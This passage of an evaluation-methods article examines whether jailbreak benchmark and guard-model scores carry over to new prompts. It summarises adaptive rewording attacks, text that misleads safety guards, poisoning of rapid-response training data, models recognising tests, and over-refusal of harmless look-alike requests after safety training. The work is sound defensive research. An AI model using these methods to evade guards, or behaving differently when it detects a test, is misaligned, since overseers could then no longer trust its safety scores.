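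Young also varied the instructions that the guards received with each prompt. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of the instructions, which Young took as a sign that it understood harm. But its accuracy also dropped the most on new prompts, so stability under changed instructions is a poor guide to how well a guard generalises.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested new requests on main models instead of guards. It regenerated AIR-Bench's prompts, added 21 risk categories, and scored 14 models on the old and new English prompts with the same judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest, scores averaged 0.06 lower on the new prompts. The largest drops were 0.20 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.19 for Kimi K2.

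Two of the 14 models scored a perfect 1 on both versions because their providers' filters blocked every prompt. Among the other 12, Kimi K2 fell from second place to seventh. New prompts can therefore change a model's rank considerably even when the average barely moves. But the old and new prompts differ in style and weren't matched for difficulty, and half of the new ones include an added appeal to authority, so novelty is only one possible cause of the drop, as in Young's study.

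### Unseen attack families and adaptive attackers

A test on an unseen attack family requires keeping the whole family out of training. If a developer trains on some role-play attacks and tests on others, a good result may only show that the model recognises role-play. Developers can do this for their own models, as in the next section's experiments, but outsiders rarely know what a company has trained on. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, proposes using attack patterns created after the model's training data ended. The tester still has to check that a new pattern uses a new mechanism, because a recent attack can reuse an old mechanism with a different story.

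An attacker can try again after a refusal. When Golchin and Wetter revised the prompts that had failed, the mean attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 87.54% to 96.47% after two more rounds. On HarmBench, it rose from 79.10% to 91.60% after four more. By the last round, every model's rate was between 90% and 100% on all three benchmarks.

Some models look much safer after one round than after several. On StrongREJECT, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted 26% of the reworded requests in the first round but only 10% by the fourth. A report on an adaptive test should state how many attempts the attacker had and what feedback it received. People should also check some of the attacks that succeeded in later rounds, since repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will mistakenly count a failed attack as a success.

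### Four causes of a score that doesn't carry over

A model may have memorised the test prompts. If testers can search the training data, they can look for the prompts directly. If they can't, they can use an indirect check that *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes. It compares how predictable the benchmark is to the model with how predictable memorised text and unseen text are. A positive result shows only that the model was probably trained on the prompts. To refuse them from memory, it must also have learned that refusal was the right response.

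*Gate AI* says public prompt-injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model, including the one under test. It suggests checking whether detectors score higher on datasets that appear more often online. This check would be useful but not conclusive, because widely copied datasets may also be older and easier.

A model may instead have learned surface cues, such as words that often appear in harmful requests. It could then do well on new requests that use the same words but fail when an attacker avoids them. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested how well a classifier could separate the two labels in public safety datasets, such as harmful and harmless, using only the counts of words and two-word phrases in each example.

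They measured the classifier's performance by AUROC, the chance that it gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Fourteen of the 26 datasets they examined had data suitable for this test, and the AUROC on those ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. A classifier can therefore do very well on some safety datasets without understanding the requests.

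This result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that any particular guard uses it. Some link between words and harm is also expected, because requests about weapons tend to mention weapons. To check whether a model relies on the words, a tester can pair each harmful request with a harmless one that shares most of its vocabulary. For the café request, this could be "Write twenty replies to five-star reviews of my café". A model that reacts mainly to "five-star reviews" will treat both requests alike.

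Builders also need to check paired requests for cues that reveal which one is harmful. Wu and Wei created about 523,000 pairs for one dataset and found that certain words appeared more often on one side. Pairs with "never" only in the harmful request outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 13,896. Editing reduced that difference to 7,377. A label check also flagged 5.26% of the pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear.

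The public prompts may be easier than the new ones, even if no model has seen either set. Whoever wrote the new prompts may have kept only those that current models failed, or used a style already known to fool them.

Finally, a model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. This probably doesn't explain Young's results, since a guard model does the same task in a test as in use, but it could affect a main model.

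### Models that recognise a test

Known benchmark requests may be easy to recognise, because many state a crime in one blunt sentence with no context. Developers now discuss this problem in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and risks. Six days after releasing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The card tells readers to interpret the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being evaluated. It also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it.

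Counting a model's remarks about being tested is an imperfect way to measure whether it recognizes tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent and differently phrased refusals, and less to any change in how the model reasons about tests.

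A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI warns that a model may stop writing out its reasoning about oversight during training. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also looks for signs of recognition in the model's internal activations and studies the effect of suppressing them.

Rewording prompts may not remove evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, reports that signals of this awareness persisted after researchers rewrote the prompts. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

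It remains unclear how much attack success on a fixed set of harmful requests changes when a model identifies them as a likely test, or in which direction. The model may refuse more readily, or it may treat answering as harmless because nobody will use the response. Using requests from real conversations is one way to reduce the problem. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from production traffic as well as ones written by human red-teamers.

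### A matched comparison

To find out whether exposure to known prompts explains a drop, a tester needs new prompts that are otherwise similar. The comparison could work like this:

1. The tester draws a random sample of harmful public prompts. For each one, a writer creates a new partner with the same harm category, attack mechanism, length and directness, without trying it on any model.
2. The writer also creates a harmless twin for every prompt, old and new.
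3. Raters who don't know which prompts are public score them for severity, clarity and how openly they state their aim. The writer replaces any partner whose ratings differ noticeably from the original's.
4. The tester sends all the prompts to the model in random order, with the same settings and number of tries. People check a sample of the judge's verdicts from each group.
5. The tester compares the results on known and new harmful prompts, then checks the harmless twins to see whether the model is refusing too much.

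About 290 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in safe responses from 80% to 70%, assuming the responses are independent. Young's 145 new prompts were enough to reveal a drop of more than 50 percentage points, but a study of that size could easily miss a 10-point drop.

Two further comparisons help to separate the causes. In one, the tester removes overt warning words from some of the new requests. In the other, the tester places some requests in realistic conversations. The table shows the pattern to expect if only one cause is at work:

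| Cause | Known prompts compared with matched new ones | New requests with and without warning words | Bare requests compared with realistic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised prompts | Drop | No drop | No drop |
| Learned surface cues | No drop if the vocabulary is similar | Drop | Little or no drop |
| Easier public prompts | No drop after matching | No drop | No drop |
| Test recognition | No drop if both look like tests | Little or no drop | Drop |

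Several causes may act together, and some of the changes affect difficulty. For example, removing warning words can make a request's aim harder for even a person to see, so raters should score the altered requests as well. The harmless twins provide another check, because a model that relies on warning words should also refuse harmless requests that contain them.

Raters can miss differences in difficulty, so running the comparison on a reference model trained before the public prompts appeared also helps. Suppose a guard blocks 90% of the known prompts and 65% of the new ones, while the reference blocks 70% and 60%. The guard's score drops 25 points and the reference's drops 10, which leaves 15 points that difficulty doesn't explain. This calculation assumes that harder prompts lower both scores by the same amount, so it works poorly if either model's score is close to 0% or 100%.

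Random assignment gives the strongest evidence of whether scores hold for new prompts. A developer can write all the prompts in one batch, randomly choose half for training, and test the model on both halves. The only systematic difference between the halves is then whether the model trained on them, so the gap in scores measures how much it gained from seeing those particular prompts. Outsiders can do something similar by publishing a random half, keeping the other half private, and testing models trained later. They would still need evidence that a developer had used the published half, because a small gap could mean either that the model generalises well or that it never saw the published prompts.

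## Training on a condensed set and testing on unseen attacks

A developer can also train a model on a condensed set, hoping the model will resist attacks that aren't in the set. The cleanest way to test this would be to train one copy of a model on the condensed set and another on the full pool, then try both on attack families that neither has seen. No published study appears to have done this. Several similar studies suggest that a few hundred to a few thousand examples can provide much of the protection, but that training on the hardest prompts makes a model refuse more harmless requests.

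### Splitting by attack family

The usual way to test a trained model is to shuffle all the attack prompts, train on 80% and test on the rest. Nearly every attack family then appears in both parts, so the result doesn't show how the model handles an unseen one. A sounder experiment splits the pool by attack family:

1. The developer sets one family aside and doesn't use it to choose prompts, adjust settings or decide when to stop training.
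2. They also divide the seed requests, so that no request appears in both training and testing.
3. From the remaining families, they make three training sets: the full pool, the distilled set, and a random subset the same size as the distilled set.
4. They train one copy of the model on each set, with the same number of training steps, and a fourth copy on harmless prompts only.
5. They test every copy, and the original model, on new prompts from the known families, on the unseen family, and on harmless requests in the same disguises.
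6. They repeat the experiment with each family set aside in turn.

The random subset shows whether the choice of prompts matters or only their number. The copy trained on harmless prompts shows which changes any training would have caused.

These invented results show what a split by prompt can hide:

| Training data | Attack success, known families | Attack success, unseen family | Disguised harmless requests refused |
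|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Full pool (10,000 prompts) | 3% | 14% | 20% |
| Random subset (500) | 7% | 20% | 18% |
| Distilled set (500) | 3% | 31% | 45% |

A split by prompt gives only the first column of results, where the distilled set looks as good as a pool twenty times its size. On the unseen family, it lowers attack success by only 9 points, compared with 20 for the random subset. The last column suggests why. The model now refuses nearly half of the harmless requests in disguise, so it has probably learned to react to the disguises themselves. (This is also one possible reason why some models in the MLCommons benchmark did better under attack.)

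The number of attack families limits how precise the result can be, however many prompts each contains. If the drop in attack success varies between families with a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% margin of error on the average drop is about 24 points with four families and 10 points with twelve.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) uses this kind of split to test a detector for attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. The detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks when each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, and it raised no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts for training and testing seem to come from the same collection, so the detector could have learned to recognize that collection and flagged everything else.

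There is good evidence that classifiers can learn to recognise a prompt's source dataset instead of the attack itself. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, using the internal values of four language models. AUROC was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher under an ordinary train-test split than when a whole dataset was held out for testing. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. If all the harmless prompts come from one or two datasets, recognising the source is enough to get the label right. A developer should therefore hold out sources of harmless prompts as well as attack families.

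### How far small training sets go

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) tested models on topics and attack styles absent from training. For most models, the bulk of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples, although Qwen 2.5 7B kept improving roughly in line with the amount of data. This is encouraging for small sets, but the result comes from varying the amount of data, not how it was chosen.

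Variety may matter more than quantity. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained a model to draft an answer and check it before replying. Training on 500 of the 80,000 examples already gave strong protection. In a separate comparison, a model trained on 63,000 examples from one source resisted two unseen attack methods less well than a model trained on the full set, which added three more attack methods. If 500 examples are nearly enough, the extra 17,000 probably helped by adding variety. However, one of the two unseen methods extends an attack in the training data, so it is closer to a new variant than to a new family.

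*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) makes the most striking claim for careful selection. Training on 40,000 examples reduced attack success to between 1.0% and 2.5% on three safety benchmarks, and training on 700 selected examples did about as well. Reaching a similar result took 21,566 examples when they were chosen by keyword and 5,616 when they were chosen by a language-model judge. The comparison lacks a random set of 700 examples, which it needs because the previous study got strong results from a sample of only 500.

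### Hard prompts and over-refusal

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, compared selected prompts with a random set of equal size. They sent 5,000 attack prompts to Llama 3 8B, collected 64 responses to each, and kept the 2,388 prompts that succeeded on some tries but not all. They then trained copies of the model on its own safe responses to either the hardest half of these prompts or a random half. For two further copies, they added an equal number of harmless prompts that look like attacks.

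| Training data | Attack success | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half, plus disguised harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half, plus disguised harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse about four in five harmless requests that looked like attacks. Attack success fell sharply, but much of that fall must come from the model refusing anything written in a familiar attack format. The figures for ordinary harmless prompts rule out the training process itself as the main cause.

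Adding disguised harmless prompts reduced the problem but didn't solve it. With those prompts included, choosing the hardest half lowered attack success by 2.8 points compared with the random half, but raised refusals of disguised harmless requests by 19 points. A smaller Llama model showed the same trade-off. Choosing the hardest half therefore made the model stricter, but these results don't establish that it made the model better at recognising harm.

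The test prompts in the table come from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the table only shows how the models handle new prompts from that dataset. On a second dataset, WildGuardMix, the 8B model's attack success rate went from 3.2% before training to 2.9% after training on the mixed set with the hardest half, and to 4.4% with the random half. The smaller model's rate fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest half and 3.8% with the random half.

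Gupta and colleagues also had to drop the five prompts that succeeded on every try, because the model never produced a safe response to train on. A distilled set chosen for high attack success could lose many more prompts this way, unless the developer gets safe responses from another model or from people.

An attack's success rate may also be a poor guide to its value as training material. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, measured how much each of ten types of attack helped to defend a model. In this test, they put examples of the attack, along with safe responses, in the model's instructions instead of retraining it. The correlation between success and defensive value was only 0.215. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but was the second most useful type for defence. With only ten types, the true correlation could plausibly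 lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.8.

They then compared ways to choose a few types for the defence. Resisting attacks counts for 80% of the score and answering harmless requests for 20%.

| Choice of attack types | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Random (average of five draws) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Chosen by measured benefit | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Choosing by success did slightly worse than chance with two types and much better with four, so it isn't a reliable rule. Choosing by measured benefit means repeatedly adding whichever type most improves the defended model. This did best with both two and four types, but picking four types out of ten this way takes 34 rounds of building and testing a defence. The developer also has to measure the benefit on different attack families from those in the final test, or the choice will be fitted to that test.

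### Rapid Response and what followed

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from even fewer prompts in *Rapid Response*. To test whether a developer can block a new kind of attack after seeing a single example, they took one example from each of six attack strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 variants per strategy. They then trained a guard model on these variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.

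The trained guard reduced attack success by an average of 99.6% across three protected models on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% on altered versions of those strategies. These are relative reductions, so an attack that used to work half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in the first case and 3.2% in the second.

The generated variants accounted for much of the drop in attack success. Average attack success across both tests was 12% without them and about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per strategy. A small distilled set may therefore be more useful as a starting point for generating training variants than as the whole training set.

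The altered strategies aren't new attack families. For example, the altered version of an attack that encodes the request used a different code. To test an unseen family, the researchers would have had to train on five strategies and test on the sixth.

Every defence Peng and colleagues tried also raised refusals of harmless requests. They call the increase minimal for the trained guard, but they plot it without giving a number. They measured it on ordinary chatbot requests from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training prompts, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the guard. Few ordinary requests resemble attacks, so this test also can't detect the problem that Gupta and colleagues found.

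Anthropic has since adopted the approach in its ASL-3 safeguards, a set of protections for its more capable models. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that attackers can exploit it by tampering with the examples they supply. When tampered material made up 1% of the training data, the guard wrongly blocked up to 100% of a targeted kind of harmless prompt. In another version of the attack, it missed up to 96% of harmful prompts. Eighteen tampered examples were enough for a training set of 6,000, because the system generated several variants from each.

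The smaller the starting set, the more influence each example has. In the original experiment, which used one example per strategy, a single bad example could have affected a sixth of the attack data. Anyone who expands a distilled set this way should know where each prompt came from and have people read a sample of the generated variants.

### A guard tested on held-out families

*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, October 2026) describes a stricter test. The attacks add text that misleads a guard into passing a harmful request. Kanwat trained a small guard called Shieldstral on some families of these attacks and tested it on other families, with wording also absent from training. Attack success fell from 75.0% to 0.8% in one training run and 1.6% in another.

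These rates count only requests that the guard catches when there is no attack. Even without an attack, Shieldstral caught just 47% of harmful requests and let the rest through, and the training didn't change that.

Kanwat's method teaches the guard to score a text at least as high as the original guard scored its most harmful part. For comparison, Kanwat also tried plain adversarial training, which simply labels each example as harmful or harmless. Before the test, Kanwat had predicted that the plain version would either cope less well with unseen families or wrongly flag more harmless text that resembles an attack. It did neither:

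| Guard | Success of held-out attacks | Plain harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful text in a different position caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 47% | 6% | 100% |
| Kanwat's method | 1.2–2.0% | 46–47% | 5% | 100% |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.9–1.1% | 83–85% | 13–15% | 8–9% |

(The first column differs from the earlier figures because this comparison used fixed wording for each family.)

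The plain version flagged none of the harmless lookalikes, but 380 of the 500 were in its training data, so that result is weak evidence. Its success on held-out families is more convincing. It also caught far more plain harmful requests but raised more false alarms on harmless ones.

The last column shows that when the harmful text was in a different position, the plain version missed more than nine out of ten cases that the original guard had caught. The held-out families couldn't expose this, because they put the harmful text in the same place as nearly all the training attacks. Holding out families tests only the ways they differ from the training attacks, so a developer should list what the two have in common and vary that too.

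An adaptive attack exposed another gap in the guard trained with Kanwat's method. Kanwat first tried 684 fixed variants, with new wording, on each of 50 requests, and at least one variant beat the guard on four of them. A search that used the guard's score to revise its text up to 300 times succeeded on 47. For 26 of those 47, the search also found ordinary harmless text that was enough by itself to beat the guard. Real attackers often see only whether a request passed, which would make the search harder. Even so, testing only the fixed variants would make the guard look much stronger than it is against this search. Kanwat notes that other defences based on fine-tuning have also fallen to adaptive attacks.

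Measuring over-refusal again revealed a problem that attack success didn't show. When Kanwat applied the same method to Llama Guard 3 1B, attack success on held-out families fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the guard also flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained the misleading addition, up from 2.4%. On Shieldstral, that rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.7%. Llama Guard seems to have learned partly to flag the addition itself. Kanwat doesn't know why the two guards differ.

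### Training on combinations of techniques

A developer could instead reduce published attacks to a short list of basic techniques and train on combinations of them. If new attacks mostly recombine old techniques, this condensed set would cover many attacks nobody has written yet.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) tried a version of this. It trained models on fixed combinations of basic operations, then used reinforcement learning to help them recognise other combinations. It then tested the models on four types of attack built from different operations. Protection against these attacks improved strongly when the training operations came from some published attacks, but only to a limited extent when they came from others. The choice of operations therefore matters, just as the choice of prompts does in an ordinary distilled set.

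The test has to distinguish new combinations of known techniques from new techniques. Ten techniques form 45 pairs. If a developer trains on 28 random pairs and tests on the other 17, the model will almost certainly have seen every technique in training. Leaving out two techniques entirely also gives 28 pairs for training and 17 for testing, but every test pair then contains at least one technique the model hasn't seen. Good results on the first test and poor ones on the second would mean that developers have to add to the list whenever someone invents a technique.

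Any list may also be limited in what it can achieve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a contest between a defender and an attacker who hides a harmful aim by combining skills, and finds that the attacker has an inherent advantage.

### Commercial models against recombined attacks

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran their 1,500 recombined attacks on commercial models. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subject areas, such as biology or cybersecurity.

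| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

This is strong evidence that the first two models resist known techniques much better than the other two, and that the resistance extends to many combinations. Some combinations could still succeed. None of the 1,000 random ones did, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share that succeed at about 0.3%, or around 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations.

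The threshold is also stricter than it looks, because the automated judge undercounts successful attacks. In a sample labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. At those rates, an attack that worked on 75% of requests would score about 58% and wouldn't count as universal. The test also left out adaptive attacks, the kind that defeated Kanwat's guard.

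The results also can't show what training, if any, produced the resistance. FAR.AI tested the models through their companies' online services, where separate filters may screen requests and responses. From outside, it is hard to tell whether the model refused an attack or a filter blocked it. Timm and colleagues plausibly credit more than a year of work on layered safeguards, but they couldn't test this by switching off one layer at a time. The companies could run the same attacks with the filters removed, and then on versions of the model trained with and without particular attack families.

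## Keeping a set hidden, renewing it and retiring it

The builder of a distilled set has to decide how much of it to publish. Publishing everything lets other researchers repeat the results and find mistakes, but it also gives attackers a list of prompts that work and lets developers train on the prompts, which spoils the set as a test.

### Ways to release a set

| Release | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
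|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone can download it | Every prompt, label and verdict | Developers can train on it and attackers can reuse it |
| Gated: people apply and accept terms | The same, if they get access | One leak makes it open |
| Partly public: a sample is open | The sample | Outsiders have to trust that the rest is similar |
| Hidden: only the builder and auditors see it | The method and the totals | Outsiders can't find faulty prompts |

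Maple and colleagues give JailbreakBench as an example of the open approach, since it requires submissions to be open too. SORRY-Bench is gated.

The risk of misuse is greater for attack prompts than for seed requests, which anyone could write. Zhang and colleagues see little risk in releasing JBDistill's code, because the attack methods it runs were already public. That argument is weaker for a finished set, because its prompts have already been selected for transferring between models, which saves an attacker that work. Companies can patch the models they host, but not the copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

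A developer with a copy of the judge could use it to block every response it marks as harmful and get a perfect score, as McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. But if the judge is secret, outsiders can't measure its errors, so the builder should at least publish its error rates on human-labelled responses.

### AILuminate's practice and official sets

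AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from MLCommons, combines several of these options. Ghosh and colleagues describe a practice set and an official set, both drawn at random from the same pool. Each has 12,000 English prompts, with 1,000 for each of twelve hazards. MLCommons publishes about 1,200 of the practice prompts and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential and uses it for grading.

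MLCommons also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does well on the older prompts but noticeably worse on the newly added ones, it may have overfitted to the older prompts.

For version 1.0, MLCommons did not search the internet for leaked prompts or plant canaries, according to the paper's own checklist. A canary is a distinctive string hidden in a dataset, and a model that can reproduce it has probably trained on that dataset.

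Keeping a file private also doesn't hide the prompts from a company whose hosted model receives them during a test. This is one reason MLCommons limited its jailbreak benchmark to open-weight models, which let it control what happened to the data. The results therefore don't cover closed commercial models.

### What the jailbreak benchmark publishes

| | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and resilience gap; averages over all models for each hazard and attack category | Each model's results for individual hazards and attack categories |
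| Attacks | The taxonomy and the general method | The attacks' names, prompts and code, and which seed requests they disguise |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | Its component models, instructions and thresholds |

Maple and colleagues treat every disclosure as irreversible. They withhold the attacks to avoid helping attackers and to stop developers from tuning models to those attacks.

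They withhold the detailed results for each model mainly because the results are too imprecise. A member organisation suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error. Version 1.0 couldn't provide adequate margins, because the judge made too many mistakes and each hazard had only 24 seed requests. Requiring margins of error would be sensible for less sensitive results too.

MLCommons's plans for later versions differ by hazard. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only averages over all models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to release results for each model once it can give margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

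The secrecy is incomplete because the seed requests come from the practice set, which developers can obtain. If a developer trained on them, the model's failure rate might have fallen more on plain requests than on disguised ones. That would widen the resilience gap and make the model look unusually vulnerable to attacks. MLCommons plans to take future seed requests from the official set.

Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect the full records under controlled conditions. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code, which is helpful but less convincing than an outside review. A builder can strengthen later audits by publishing a cryptographic hash of the hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor can then confirm that the prompts are unchanged.

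### How long public benchmarks stay useful

McGregor and colleagues assessed 26 benchmarks for their BenchRisk project. They listed ways a benchmark can mislead its users and gave each a severity from 0 to 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Precautions reduce the severity, the likelihood or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Refusing tests on demand cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns the difference, 0.56 points. The researchers convert the total points for each kind of risk to a scale from 0 to 100.

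AILuminate scored 75 on longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and 20 of the 26 scored 11 or less. AIR-Bench scored 4 and Anthropic Red Team scored 5, so anyone who distils a set from either should assume that developers have already seen the prompts.

The scores measure precautions, weighted by expert judgement, and can't be converted into years of useful life. The researchers compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on ARC-AGI's private version, but the researchers say seven benchmarks are far too few to draw conclusions. AILuminate's high score needs some caution because at least one BenchRisk author worked on AILuminate, and the list of risks grew out of problems found while building it and its predecessor. Academic benchmarks score low partly because they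 usually publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

Hidden prompts become less useful with repeated testing. Entrants in ARC-AGI competitions ran about 10,000 evaluations over four years, and its creators think the test is now overfitted. Developers can use each score to decide which changes to keep, even if they never see a prompt. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally safe versions of a model on 1,000 hidden prompts, and each version has a true failure rate of 8%. If the results vary independently, the best version will have a measured failure rate of about 5.9% by luck. A benchmark builder should therefore limit and count the runs.

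### Comparing a public half with a hidden half

A builder can publish a random half of the set and later compare models' results on the two halves. The builder should split the set by seed request, so that all disguised versions of a request fall in the same half.

If a model's failure rate is $p_1$ on $n_1$ public prompts and $p_2$ on $n_2$ hidden ones, the 95% interval for the gap is

$$(p_2-p_1)\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

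Suppose the rates are 5% and 8%, with 1,000 prompts in each half. The interval for the 3-point gap is about 0.8 to 5.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 prompts in each half, the interval runs from −3.8 to 9.8 and includes zero. Even with 1,000 per half, the test would miss a true gap of this size more than one time in five.

These intervals assume independent prompts. If each half consists of 200 seed requests, each in five disguises, and verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.3, the interval for the larger test widens to about −0.2 to 6.2. A distilled set of a few hundred prompts can therefore reveal only severe overfitting.

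A small gap is also less reassuring than it looks, because both halves contain the same attack families. As in the training experiments, the builder needs to keep at least one whole family out of the public half and report its results separately.

### Three benchmarks with known or possible exposure

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) divides 820 reasoning problems into 615 public and 205 private ones, and estimates each model's ability separately on the two parts. The median difference between the two estimates was 0.13 logits, on a leaderboard that spanned about 3 logits. All 820 problems were private until after the tests, so no model could have trained on them. The small difference therefore shows that the two parts are well matched, which makes it a good baseline for later models.

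The researchers plan to review any model whose gap exceeds two standard errors. If they calculate those errors the same way as their published confidence intervals, the threshold is roughly 0.12 logits. The median gap among unexposed models is larger than that, so the rule would flag more than half of them. It would be safer to base the threshold on the unexposed models' gaps, 95% of which were below about 0.45 logits.

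*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 1,000 tasks that require outside tools into public and private halves and tested 20 models. At a pass rate of 70%, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the halves is about 5.7 points. A gap of nearly 10 points would need an explanation, but it wouldn't prove memorisation. Among 20 models, about one should exceed the margin by chance. Tasks that use the same tool may succeed or fail together, which makes the true margin wider, and the tasks call live services that could malfunction during one half of the test. Memorisation becomes more plausible if the gap appears only in models trained after the public half was released.

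Neither benchmark shows how large a gap real contamination would produce. Measuring that requires a system that has definitely seen the prompts. Systems were contaminated on purpose for NOHARM, a medical benchmark, and the builder of an attack set could do the same by training a small open model to refuse the public prompts. Suppose the model's failure rate falls from 30% to 2% on the public half. If it falls only to 25% on the hidden half, the test can easily detect this kind of exposure. If it falls to 4%, the test would probably miss it, because what the model learned carries over to the rest of the pool.

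### Rebuilding the set

Once developers know a set too well, the builder can rerun the selection and exclude the old prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried this with JBDistill and compared how the old and new sets ranked ten models. The Kendall correlation was 0.822. This is the share of model pairs that both sets put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if D pairs changed order,

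$$\frac{45-2D}{45}=0.822$$

and D is 4. The other 41 pairs kept their order. As with the reversals after removing a model family, chance could easily explain these four.

This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on particular prompts, but it doesn't show that rebuilding the set fixes overfitting, because none of the ten models had trained on the first set. The new set also used the same seed requests, attack methods and development models, so a developer who had learned to block those methods would probably do well on it too. A renewal should therefore add new seed requests and attack families, and replace development models that no longer resemble current ones.

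The second set may also be weaker, since the most successful prompts in the pool went into the first. An unchanged model could then have a lower attack success rate on the second set.

### Linking versions with anchor prompts

Suppose model A has an attack success rate of 40% on version 1 and model B has 30% on version 2. Model B may be safer, or version 2 may be easier to resist. Anchor prompts, which appear unchanged in both versions, help distinguish these explanations. The simplest method is to compare the models on the anchors alone, but with 50 anchors the margin of error on each rate is about 13 percentage points.

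Item response theory makes better use of the data. The builder fits each version separately, which gives every anchor two difficulty estimates on two different scales. The anchors' means (m) and standard deviations (s) on those scales then convert an ability θ from version 2 to version 1:

$$\theta_1 = A\,\theta_2 + B,\qquad A=\frac{s_1}{s_2},\qquad B=m_1-A\,m_2$$

If the anchors have a mean difficulty of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in version 1, and 0.3 and 1.0 in version 2, then A is 1.2 and B is 0.44. A model with an ability of 1.0 on the version 2 scale would have 1.64 on the version 1 scale.

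Another option is to freeze the difficulty estimates and use them to score each new model on whichever prompts it answers. Patel and colleagues tested this by leaving out one of 47 model configurations at a time, refitting the rest, and scoring the missing one. Its estimated ability was never more than 0.063 logits from the original estimate. This supports using frozen estimates for similar models, but the test included no new prompts.

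Anchors have to stay hidden. If developers train on them, the anchors become easier for new models while the other prompts don't, and the conversion makes those models look safer than they are. A builder can spot a few leaked anchors because their difficulty falls much more than that of the other anchors, but this check fails if all the anchors leak together.

The judge has to stay the same too. If a builder changes it, the new judge should score the stored responses from the previous version of the benchmark, so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken for a change in the models. No such rescoring connects versions 0.5 and 1.0 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark.

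### When to retire a set

| Sign | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most models score close to 0% or 100% | Recalculate separability on current models | Stop using the set for ranking |
| Newer models do better on the public half, but older ones don't | Compare the halves | Use the public half only for training |
| New prompts of similar difficulty draw more harmful responses | Write matched prompts | Replace the old prompts |
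| Hidden prompts have leaked | Look for the canary online and in models' output | Retire the leaked prompts at once |
| The judge makes more mistakes on newer models | Have people label recent responses | Change the judge and rescore |
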